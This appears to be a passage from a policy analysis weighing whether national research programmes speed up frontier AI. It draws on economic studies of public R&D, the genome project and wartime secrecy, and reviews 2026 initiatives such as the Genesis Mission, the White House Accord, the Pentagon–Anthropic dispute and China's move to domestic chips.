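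Celera's entry was probably still good for the speed of genetics as a whole. Its genes stayed under restriction for about 1.4 years on average. If each of those years delayed research on a gene by a full year, the average delay across the whole genome would be about one month per gene. Celera's entry would have made up for this if it brought the rest of the public sequence forward by more than about a month, and it may have brought it forward by as much as two years. Researchers also wouldn't have had Celera's genes any earlier without the company. But they lost the chance to make full use of an early discovery, and Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera in return for open data might have avoided this loss.

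### Why the genome project finished early and the others fell short

| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone know how to reach the goal? | no | no, for most of the AI goals | yes, by 1998 |
| Were the results open? | yes | partly | yes, within a day |
| Did outside competitors remain? | yes, makers of ordinary computers | yes, the computer industry | yes, Celera from 1998 |

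Most of the difference comes from how well people understood the technical path. By 1998 geneticists knew how to sequence DNA, and more money and machines produced more sequence. They could also measure how much of the genome was left. The computing programmes needed ideas that nobody had, and more money couldn't produce them on a schedule. Their useful results came mostly from things DARPA and ICOT could buy or build directly, such as parallel machines, a chip-making service and trained people.

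Competition helped the genome project because both sides were trying to produce the same thing. The public laboratories could see that they were behind and knew how to speed up. ICOT also had fast-moving competitors in the computer industry, but it had committed itself to a different kind of machine and couldn't respond by doing more of the same work.

Openness had its largest effect on the work that came after these projects. Thousands of researchers already wanted the genome, so even a short delay in access reduced the research they could do. ICOT, which ran Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, also gave its software away, but few people had a use for it, and the United States found little in the project that it wanted to copy.

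None of the three programmes absorbed its private competitors, which limited the damage when a programme chose the wrong approach. Japan's logic programming effort took up about a quarter of one percent of what its electronics industry spent on research, and the companies went on improving ordinary computers. If the ministry had merged those companies into ICOT and made them follow one plan, the mistake could have set the whole industry back years.

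## Statistical studies of public research spending

Single programmes such as the bomb, fusion and the genome can't show what public research money usually does, so economists have compared hundreds of budgets, industries and companies. The main difficulty is that governments don't hand out research money at random. Money that goes mostly to struggling industries will seem to do harm, while money that goes to thriving ones will seem to do more good than it does. The better studies therefore use changes in funding that had little to do with the state of the research, such as the rise in American defence budgets after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

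### The first years: more research or higher pay?

Public money can raise research spending quickly without producing much more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of trained scientists changes slowly. So when the government spends more, employers compete for the same people and bid up their pay. Goolsbee found this effect in American wage data, most strongly for specialists in defence work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that conventional estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

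Higher pay also affects companies that receive no public money. If a company has a fixed research budget and has to pay its scientists 5% more, it can employ about 5% fewer of them. This crowding out can start as soon as the government begins hiring.

Other evidence suggests that public money draws in private research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009. Defence research budgets rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, and these budget changes affect aircraft makers much more than textile makers. Moretti and colleagues used each country's total defence research budget to predict how much public money each industry would receive, then measured how private research responded to the predicted changes.

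"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" estimates that when an industry gets 10% more public research money, its companies spend about 5.2% more of their own money on research the next year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 9%. French data with more narrowly defined industries gave a smaller estimate, about 3.5%. In the American aerospace industry, which received about $3 billion for defence research in 2002, the main estimate implies $1.9 billion of extra private research, or 64 cents for every public dollar.

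This crowding in could have several causes. A company can reuse a laboratory that the government paid for, or apply what its scientists learned on a military contract to a civilian product. Public money can also help companies that have trouble borrowing, and one company's discoveries can make research more worthwhile for others in its industry.

Goolsbee's result and that of Moretti and colleagues can both be right, because Moretti and colleagues measured spending, and they acknowledge that more spending doesn't always mean more research. If pay rose by 2%, a 5.2% increase in spending would buy only about 3.1% more research. They also compare industries with one another, so if an aircraft maker hires an engineer away from a car maker, the comparison includes the aircraft maker's gain but doesn't subtract the car maker's loss.

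Crowding out is probably a greater danger in frontier AI than in the average industry these economists studied. The leading developers already have large laboratories and can borrow tens of billions of dollars, so they need less of what public money usually provides. They also compete for scarce chips and a small number of experienced researchers. A programme that paid for new power stations or trained more researchers would crowd out less private research than one that hired existing researchers.

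Moretti and colleagues also found that public research spending in one country increases private research in others. More American public spending on chemical research, for example, raises private chemical research in Germany as well as in the United States. This could happen because knowledge spreads or because foreign companies hurry to keep up. Either way, some of the benefit of a national programme goes to its competitors. The sample covers only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that doesn't include China. Export controls and limits on hiring might weaken the effect on a hostile rival, but fear might strengthen it.

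### Eight to fifteen years before productivity rises

The best estimate of the long-run delay comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They identified 257 large changes in the research money that Congress gave to five large American agencies from 1947 to 2019. They set aside 46 that were responses to recessions, inflation or energy shortages. The rest mostly had long-term aims, such as landing on the moon, treating cancer or closing a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union. They then traced what happened to the economy over the 15 years after each change.

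If the government spends enough more on civilian research to raise its accumulated stock of research by 1%, businesses eventually become about 0.2% more productive, meaning they produce that much more from the same labour and capital. Nothing measurable happens for several years, and the gain becomes statistically clear only 8 to 15 years after Congress approves the money. A calculation with fewer adjustments gives a final gain of 0.27%.

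Some of this gain has little to do with new inventions. After an increase in civilian research money, states and cities also build more schools, roads and power systems, which make businesses more productive. When Fieldhouse and Mertens removed the effect of this construction, a 1% larger research stock raised productivity by 0.11%, with a 95% range of 0.09% to 0.15%. They still estimate a return of 140 to 210%, so the delay doesn't mean the money was wasted.

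Defence research has a different time pattern. In the main version of their calculation, productivity rises between two and eight years after an increase in defence research, then falls back. The later fall is mostly too small to distinguish from zero, and the early gain disappears in the version with fewer adjustments. Moretti and colleagues did find that defence research raises productivity, but only slightly. They estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research from 2001 to 2004 added about 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

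Private research follows a similar path after an increase in defence research. About five years later, companies have accumulated up to 85 cents of extra research for every extra dollar of defence research. Over longer periods, they accumulate up to 88 cents less per dollar than they would have without the increase. The crowding in that Moretti and colleagues measured after one year may therefore be real but temporary. Public spending on civilian research draws in much less private research, at most 20 cents per dollar.

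So a defence programme looks more like the fast-first pattern and a civilian one more like slow-first, though the defence estimates are too uncertain to support a firm rule. Still, if private AI research rose soon after a military programme began, that would be weak evidence that the programme would speed up AI over ten years.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that the number of researchers starts to rise about three years after a civilian budget increase, and grows by up to 0.5%. New science and engineering doctorates increase only after seven or eight years, about the time it takes to set up new places and train the students. Goolsbee's pay effect is therefore likely to be strongest in the first few years, before the shortage of scientists eases, and those years matter most in a short race.

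### Wartime contracts and the space race

An emergency programme can have effects long after it ends. During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development funded a huge amount of applied research. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention the office funded to study how its contracts affected the places that received them. The contracts helped create clusters of high-technology companies across the United States, with more new businesses and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

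Gross and Sampat attribute the long-lasting effect mostly to self-reinforcing growth, in which inventors and companies move to places that already have many of them and make those places more productive. Their explanation strongly supports the idea that a short programme can permanently change where research happens, but it is weaker evidence about the national pace of research, because some of the people in a growing cluster would otherwise have invented elsewhere.

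The space race is a less encouraging case. Its effects are hard to estimate because NASA chose contractors that were already good at the work. To address this, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, took descriptions of Soviet space technology from declassified CIA reports and searched American patents from before 1958 for similar inventions. They used the matches to identify which industries in which counties happened to have the skills that a space race would need. They then followed these industries from 1947 to 1992 and compared them with industries that lacked those skills.

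The industries that benefited grew by 35 to 50% in employment, output and capital, according to *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview with Kantor and Whalley. But they didn't become much more productive, and the benefits didn't spread to other industries or neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output. The effects were about as large in the late 1980s as in the 1960s and 1970s.

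These results are hard to reconcile with those of Fieldhouse and Mertens. Using only changes in NASA's budget, they found about the same long-run productivity gain as for civilian research in general, although it arrived later. The difference may arise because NASA's discoveries benefited the whole country, which a comparison between counties would miss. In a draft of their paper, Kantor and Whalley (2023) say their estimates of technological benefits are probably too low because they leave out NASA's own research centres, its university grants and everything outside manufacturing.

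Kantor's explanation is that the moon programme combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". He means this as a criticism, since economists hope that public research will produce new knowledge that everyone can use. But a government in a race may want exactly this faster development of existing ideas. The United States succeeded in landing on the moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal, even though the programme had a small effect on output.

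The space race also shows that a government can expand an effort much faster than the average research budget suggests. NASA's contractors employed 30,500 people on its projects in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, about twelve times as many. But most of them were building and engineering things, and a frontier AI laboratory couldn't find twelve times as many leading researchers in five years.

### What secrecy does to later research

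Secrecy is one possible reason why defence research does less for productivity than civilian research. The armed forces classify much of their work, while NASA and the National Institutes of Health have offices that help companies use their discoveries. Another possible reason is that the money pays for different work. At the peak, up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar go to developing particular products, while civilian money goes more to basic research, which tends to be useful to more people. Fieldhouse and Mertens add that defence discoveries might take longer than 15 years to spread. Their comparison can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to secrecy.

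Patent secrecy orders provide a more direct test. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered the applicants behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret, most often in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), Daniel Gross found that companies subject to the orders moved their later patenting into other fields, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to sell and reduced later work that built on them.

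A few years of secrecy can therefore change the direction of research for another 15 years. Williams found that Celera's much milder restrictions reduced later genetic research by 20 to 30%. Together, these findings suggest that restricting access to a discovery harms later research. Neither figure measures the harm from secrecy inside a national AI project. A project with thousands of researchers could do much of the later work itself, whereas a wartime inventor under a secrecy order often couldn't. The harm would fall mainly on outsiders, and would affect the project only when it needed an idea that outsiders would have found.

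Most of that harm would also come late. In the first year, outside researchers can still work with everything published before the secrecy began. Over five or ten years, they fall further behind the secret research, and some move to subjects where they can use and publish new results. A government that expects a race to end within two years could reasonably accept this, but if the race lasts ten, some researchers may have left the field by then.

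### A programme that begins at the end of 2026

Suppose Congress votes a large increase in civilian research money in December 2026, and the economy responds as it did to past increases. The delays that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated would give roughly this timetable:

| Effect | Delay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending starts to rise noticeably | about 1.5 years | mid-2028 |
| More people work in research | 3 to 8 years | late 2029 to late 2034 |
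| Research spending peaks | about 6 years | late 2032 |
| Companies obtain more valuable patents | 7 to 13 years | late 2033 to late 2039 |
| Businesses become clearly more productive | 8 to 15 years | late 2034 to late 2041 |

The eventual gain could be large. Since the Second World War, the government's stock of research has averaged 6.6% of national income, which would be about $2 trillion in today's economy. Raising it by 10% would take about $200 billion of additional research. If the effect grew in proportion, businesses would be about 2% more productive by 2041, a gain equal to two years of growth at the normal rate of 1% a year.

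Many AI forecasters expect the decisive events much earlier. Aschenbrenner expects them in 2028, and Miles Brundage expects them by the end of 2027. At the end of 2028, the programme's spending would have been rising for only about six months, and its effect on productivity would still be too small to measure. Even if superintelligence came in 2032, the clear gains would arrive at least two years later.

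The programme could still slow the work in the meantime, by bidding up researchers' pay or moving them to new organisations. Under the break-even formula, the result can't be favourable if the milestone comes before the faster period begins. The programme looks much better if AGI is 15 to 30 years away, as Sarah Kreps assumed in 2025, because most of its benefits would have arrived by 2040, the earliest date in her range.

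However, an 8-to-15-year delay is too pessimistic for a project that uses its own discoveries. Productivity rises only after many businesses have adopted a new technology, but a laboratory can use a better training method the next day. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that productivity and the stock of public research rise along similar curves, which suggests that much of the delay is the time it takes to spend public money and build up that stock. The Manhattan Project, which didn't have to wait for ordinary budgets, took far less than eight years.

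### How much AI could shorten the delay

AI systems that do research could shorten the research itself, but they wouldn't necessarily help Congress release money or businesses adopt the results sooner. As an illustration, the eight years before a clear productivity gain could consist of 18 months before the money starts to flow, 36 months of research, and 42 months of adoption by businesses. The 18 months come from the budget study, and the other two numbers are invented.

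| Speed of research | Results ready for use inside the project | Results used throughout the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | mid-2031 | end of 2034 |
| 1.9 times normal | early 2030 | mid-2033 |
| 10 times normal | autumn 2028 | spring 2032 |

The middle row uses METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving by October 2026. At that speed, the project would have results about a year and a half earlier than without AI. At ten times the normal speed, the research would take less than four months, and most of the time before results would be spent waiting for the money. A government that released the money in three months instead of 18 would then have results by mid-2027. A programme's speed depends more on its budgets, contracts and building permits as AI makes research faster.

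Faster research also brings the milestone closer without a programme, since companies have the same AI systems or better ones. Suppose a milestone needs five more years of research at the normal speed. If AI makes research ten times as fast, companies reach it in six months, a year before the public funding begins. AI assistance helps the programme catch up only if the programme gains more from it than the companies do, which could happen if the government provides computing power that the companies can't get.

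Software can also do little to shorten some parts of the delay, such as building power plants or waiting for test runs to finish. A programme to improve algorithms could therefore gain more from AI assistance than one that had to wait for new buildings.

### Productivity and the date of a breakthrough

Economists chose patents, productivity and local growth because they can measure them for many projects at once, but none of these measures when a particular breakthrough happens. A national AI programme might bring AGI forward by two years but keep its methods secret, so other companies learned nothing and productivity hardly changed at first. Another might train thousands of scientists and make the economy more productive by 2041 without affecting the date of AGI.

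The estimates are also averages over many kinds of research, most of which had no deadline. An average can help a government predict the results of a large and varied research budget, but it is much less useful for predicting the result of a single project with an unusual goal. Such a project could fail completely or succeed years ahead of schedule, and even a precise estimate of the average wouldn't narrow that range much.

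Another difference is that these studies measure the effect of spending more money, while consolidation changes who controls the money and computing power a country already has. In the budget increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, government agencies spent at most 30 cents of each extra civilian research dollar on their own research. Companies, universities and jointly run research centres did the rest. The high returns on public research therefore come mostly from programmes that paid outside researchers to do more. None of the studies measured what happens when a government merges competing laboratories.

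## Current programmes in the United States and China

The current programmes in the United States and China show how each government has used its money and authority so far, though they can't show directly what a merger of AI developers would do. A programme can affect frontier development, or only how scientists, soldiers and companies use existing systems. Most of the American effort is of the second kind. China's effort to replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones also affects the frontier, because it changes which chips developers can use to train their models.

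| Programme | What the government does | Frontier or use |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | pays for AI in science and gives researchers access to models and supercomputers | almost entirely use |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | coordinates agencies and reports on risks | neither so far |
| White House Accord (US) | obtains promises of safety controls and audits | frontier developers, but not their speed |
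| Pentagon action against Anthropic (US) | penalises a developer for limiting military use | use, and the frontier only through lost revenue |
| Chip substitution (China) | presses companies to buy domestic chips | both |

### The Genesis Mission's first year

President Trump started the Genesis Mission with an executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025), he compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", but the section that sets up the programme covers only the application of AI to scientific discovery. He told the energy secretary to build a platform combining federal data, supercomputers and AI models, and to list at least 20 scientific challenges to use it on. The order doesn't merge any companies or make AGI a goal. *Genesis Mission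 Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the programme now aims to double scientific productivity within a decade.

The order gave the energy secretary 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of the challenges. The department showed it in a pre-recorded video on 22 July, a month early but after "several delays and false starts", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. One of the hardest parts to build was a single login for all users. A manager at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told FedScoop that the problem was administrative as well as technical, and that her colleagues had spent several months on it. The national laboratories already belonged to one department, so rival companies with separate owners and secrets would presumably need longer to agree on much harder questions.

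Access was still limited after the demonstration. Only approved teams with small first-stage awards can use AmSC's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, the platform's main entry point to AI models, and features such as AI agents that carry out whole workflows are not yet active, according to the gateway's official page.

The department has been quicker to hand out money. It asked for proposals in March 2026 and by July had made 278 awards, worth $250 million, to teams from 342 institutions. In October it added 12 larger awards worth $159 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One team will build a computer model of a fusion machine, another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a third will use AI to manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. Some teams will train specialised scientific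 models, but none of the awards described in the announcement is for building a more capable general-purpose AI system.

The programme's headline sums are much larger than these awards, but they are mostly promises.

| Money for Genesis | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments by federal agencies | more than $5 billion | partly dependent on future budgets |
| Commitments by companies | $2.5 billion | includes compute, model access and tokens |
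| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Senate draft for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | up to $467.8 million | not yet law |

These figures come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The agencies' total includes large sums they have not spent. The Pentagon expects to commit more than $1.3 billion, about a quarter of the $5 billion, in the 2027 fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, told FedScoop that it was making good progress but that a lack of funding limited its impact.

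The Energy Department is working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on 11 December, and Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The White House budget office has asked for another stopgap until 31 March 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that an extension at current levels looked inevitable. Genesis will therefore probably begin its second year with the same budget as its first. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January and could change the final amount.

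Some of the money may also come from other research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that, according to the White House's senior science official, overall federal research funding will probably fall in 2027. Zhang notes that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. If he is wrong, part of the programme's funding displaces other publicly funded research, and science gains less than the $5 billion suggests.

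### Why Genesis follows the frontier

Genesis researchers mostly use models that companies have already built. They choose a model through the gateway, receive a digital key and start work without arranging their own purchase. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promises $4 million of access to the company's coding agent for about 2,000 researchers and $3 million of model use for two large scientific projects. It also offers up to $10 million of use for $2.5 million, a 75% discount. Google Cloud (2026) promised $40 million in cloud credits and tokens, the units in which companies sell model output. Companies set the prices of their own products, so a contribution worth $10 million to a laboratory may cost the company much less to provide.

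The programme's progress therefore depends on the companies' progress. If OpenAI releases a better model in March, a Genesis chemist can use it soon afterwards, but the chemist's discoveries will seldom help OpenAI build its next model. The programme does help the companies in some ways. Before the July summit, more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories tested OpenAI's models on problems from their own fields and told the company how well the models did. A few Genesis projects could also eventually improve chips or power supplies. But these benefits are either small compared with what the companies spend on their own research or a long way off.

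The clearest exception is Reflection AI, a young American company that wants to build leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the company will supply models to the 17 national laboratories and use the Energy Department's compute for Genesis projects. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, argues that scientists need to take a model apart to understand it, which they can't do with closed models. Here the government is helping a developer that competes with the leaders. But Reflection had not released a public frontier model when it announced the partnership in May 2026, and the government has little compute to offer it.

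Lux, the first supercomputer built for Genesis, opened in November 2026 with about 4,000 AMD chips. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, half of its time goes to Genesis, and AMD, which helped pay for it, controls the rest. The chips have the combined peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, less than 1% of the 1.74 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If Genesis used its entire half of Lux for one 100-day training run, at 40% of peak speed, the run would use about a fourteenth as much computation as Grok 4's.

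A planned centre at Argonne National Laboratory would be much bigger, with 100,000 chips. If each chip were as fast as those in Lux, the centre would have about a seventh of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, enough to train a serious general-purpose model, though not a leading one by the time the centre opened. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Argonne expects private investors to provide at least $6 billion for the first phase. In July it was still asking companies how they might take part. Private finance would save public money, but investors will want paying customers, and the chips would otherwise probably have gone to another AI data centre.

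Genesis is also very small compared with the industry. Even if the agencies spent their $5 billion in one year, it would be about 0.6% of what five companies planned to spend in 2026. If progress rose in proportion to spending, a generous assumption because the money mostly pays for applications, the programme would bring the frontier forward by about two days a year. Model releases often slip by weeks, so nobody could detect such an effect. Genesis may well speed up fusion, medicine or materials science, but in its first year it has had no visible effect on the pace of frontier AI.

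### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House Accord

Trump has also started to coordinate the work of agencies and companies. On 4 October 2026 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its name comes from an order five days earlier that told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term covers today's systems too, so it means something much weaker than it does to Aschenbrenner. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, and will answer to the president and his chief of staff.

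The Force's main task is to write a report within 120 days, by early 2027. The report will cover risks to power, transport, finance and water, as well as standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Members will also consider whether to require laboratories to report security breaches to the government. The White House has not announced any compute, research budget or laboratory for the Force, so it can affect the pace of AI development only through its recommendations. A reporting requirement would probably slow developers only a little. Advice to waive permits for power stations could have a larger effect, but only after several years.

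Clayton favours speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he said (Hindustan Times, *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). Officials said the Force would leave companies mainly responsible for managing risk. Trump can extend its work beyond 120 days or hand it to a permanent agency, so it could become stronger. Some Democrats in Congress doubt it will achieve much without legislation.

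Developers agreed to do more under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies accepted four layers of protection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each developer is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. A second internal team is to check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor is to check it again, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the results.

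Nothing in the agreement limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. The agreement has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. An audit might delay a release by a few weeks if it uncovered a serious problem, but the company could keep training its next model in the meantime. The audits would also take some staff and compute.

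The accord could still make a later agreement on pace easier. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the text leaves open turning the measures into law. If outside auditors already worked inside every laboratory, they could in principle also check how much compute each one used for research. Developers have not agreed to anything of this kind so far.

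The US government has also intervened in individual releases. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such a delay affects customers first, and would slow frontier development only if it lasted long enough to reduce the developer's income or if the developer kept its own researchers from using the model.

### What government pressure cost Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company comply. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps its products out of defence contractors' military work.

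In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

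The direct loss was a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The larger danger was that ordinary companies with defence business would stop using Claude as a precaution. In a court filing in March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. He was arguing for a court order against the government, so he had a reason to stress the worst case.

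Investors didn't treat the damage as serious. In November Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). A loss of several billion dollars would be small by comparison. That month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's newest model first overall. The company might have done better without the dispute, but the pressure probably didn't slow its research by much.

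This case may not generalise. Anthropic had many customers outside government and could raise money easily. A smaller developer that earned half its income from defence might have had to give in or cut its research. The Pentagon also tried to change how its own forces could use a model, and it didn't take away Anthropic's chips or staff. If Hegseth had carried out his threat under the Defense Production Act, the company might have lost researchers who objected to military work, and that could have slowed it more than the lost sales.

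The government also gave up using a leading model for military work. This mattered less because it could turn to competitors. By May, Reflection AI and other companies had signed agreements to supply AI for classified systems, according to Axios. A government that had merged its developers into one project couldn't have switched suppliers. It would have had more direct control, but a conflict with the project's researchers could have delayed the whole national effort.

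The dispute hasn't stopped the two sides from working together elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House Accord four days after the company lost in the appeals court, and Anthropic was among the companies that pledged support for Genesis.

### China's switch to domestic chips

The Chinese government has pressed AI developers to buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese firms instead of Nvidia. The Chinese chips have been slower, harder to program and in shorter supply. Companies that switch therefore lose time at first, but their orders give Chinese chipmakers money and experience. If the policy works, this will speed up Chinese AI development in the long run.

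DeepSeek's experience in 2025 is the best-known example of these early delays. The Financial Times reported in August that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model after its R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model for users). The newspaper's sources said these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May.

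If that account is right, official encouragement delayed one of China's best developers by at least three months. But the report relied on unnamed sources and also mentioned slow preparation of the training data. The Information had reported in June that DeepSeek's chief executive was unhappy with the new model's performance. Some of the delay might therefore have happened whichever chips DeepSeek used.

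Training is harder to run than inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Inference consists of many separate requests, so if a chip fails while processing one, another chip can take over. A country replacing foreign chips with its own will therefore usually be able to use them for inference before it can use them for training.

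*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle a good deal of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is progress, because serving live customers is a much tougher test than a demonstration, and DeepSeek has published code that other companies can use. But Huawei's chips had already proved usable for inference in 2025, and this doesn't show that DeepSeek can train a frontier model on them.

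Moving inference to domestic chips can still speed up training indirectly. Suppose a developer has 100,000 Nvidia chips and uses half of them to serve customers. If Huawei can supply enough chips to take over that work, the developer can double the number of Nvidia chips it uses for research and training. If computing power would otherwise grow fourfold a year, this doubling is a one-time gain of about six months.

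Chip supply remains China's main difficulty. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

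The computing power of the largest AI data centres is doubling every seven months, so 7% suggests that the Chinese site is roughly 27 months behind. Chinese models aren't necessarily that far behind, because developers can spread work over several sites, rent chips abroad and make up for some of the shortage with better methods.

China is further ahead in another kind of computing. LineShine, a machine at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers since June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. The ranking measures performance on the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, whereas AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. Lux scores only about a sixth as high as Frontier, an older machine in the same laboratory, because it was built for AI. LineShine's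 first place is good evidence that the Chinese state can build a very large computer, but it is little help in judging how quickly Chinese companies can train models.

### Separating Chinese policy from American export controls

China's shortage of AI chips has two political causes. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, and the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the chips they could still get. The timing of these decisions helps distinguish their effects.

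| Date | Government | Decision | Immediate effect on Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them | lower |
| April 2025 | United States | requires a licence for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | lower |
| July 2025 | United States | says it will allow H20 sales again | higher |
| August 2025 | China | urges companies to avoid the H20 | lower |
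| September 2025 | China | tells large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China | lower |
| November 2025 | China | bars foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres | lower |
| December 2025 | United States | says it will allow sales of the more powerful H200 | higher |
| January 2026 | China | first blocks H200 imports, then approves some | uncertain |

For the Chinese decisions, the table relies on reports by Bloomberg, the Financial Times and Reuters, because officials gave much of their guidance privately. From August 2025, the American government was willing to let Nvidia sell some chips that the Chinese government did not want companies to buy. Companies that went without those chips did so because of Chinese policy, while the export controls kept them from buying Nvidia's best chips.

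The two causes affect each other. Officials would have found it much harder to persuade companies to buy Huawei chips if Nvidia's best ones had been freely available. American restrictions also cover the machines and advanced memory that China needs to make AI chips, so they are partly responsible for Huawei's low output. The compute gap that Epoch AI measured at a Huawei site is therefore mostly evidence of how few chips China can make, and doesn't measure how much computing power companies lost by following official advice.

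Suppose Chinese developers could have bought 100 units of computing power without either policy, 50 with only the American controls, and 35 with both. The controls reduced their supply by 50 units, and Chinese pressure to use domestic chips reduced it by another 15. Blaming the whole 65-unit gap on the switch to domestic chips would overstate its effect more than fourfold. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones. Chinese pressure was probably the larger cause of DeepSeek's failed training run, because the company had Nvidia chips it could go back to.

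Whether the switch to domestic chips eventually puts Chinese developers ahead depends on whether China could otherwise have kept importing chips. Suppose the switch slows them to 70% of their normal pace for two years from mid-2025, and that domestic chips then let them work at the normal pace. They lose 7.2 months of progress over the two years, and never recover it if imports would otherwise have continued. But suppose the United States would have cut off all chip sales after those two years, and that developers without a domestic supply would then have worked at 60% of the normal pace. In that case, domestic chips gain them 0.4 months of progress every month after the cutoff, which makes up the loss in 18 months, around the start of 2029.

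So the policy is partly insurance. The American government banned a chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, which gave Chinese officials good reason to doubt the supply. A developer that wants the best model next year has little reason to take this precaution, since most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. That helps explain why officials had to apply pressure.

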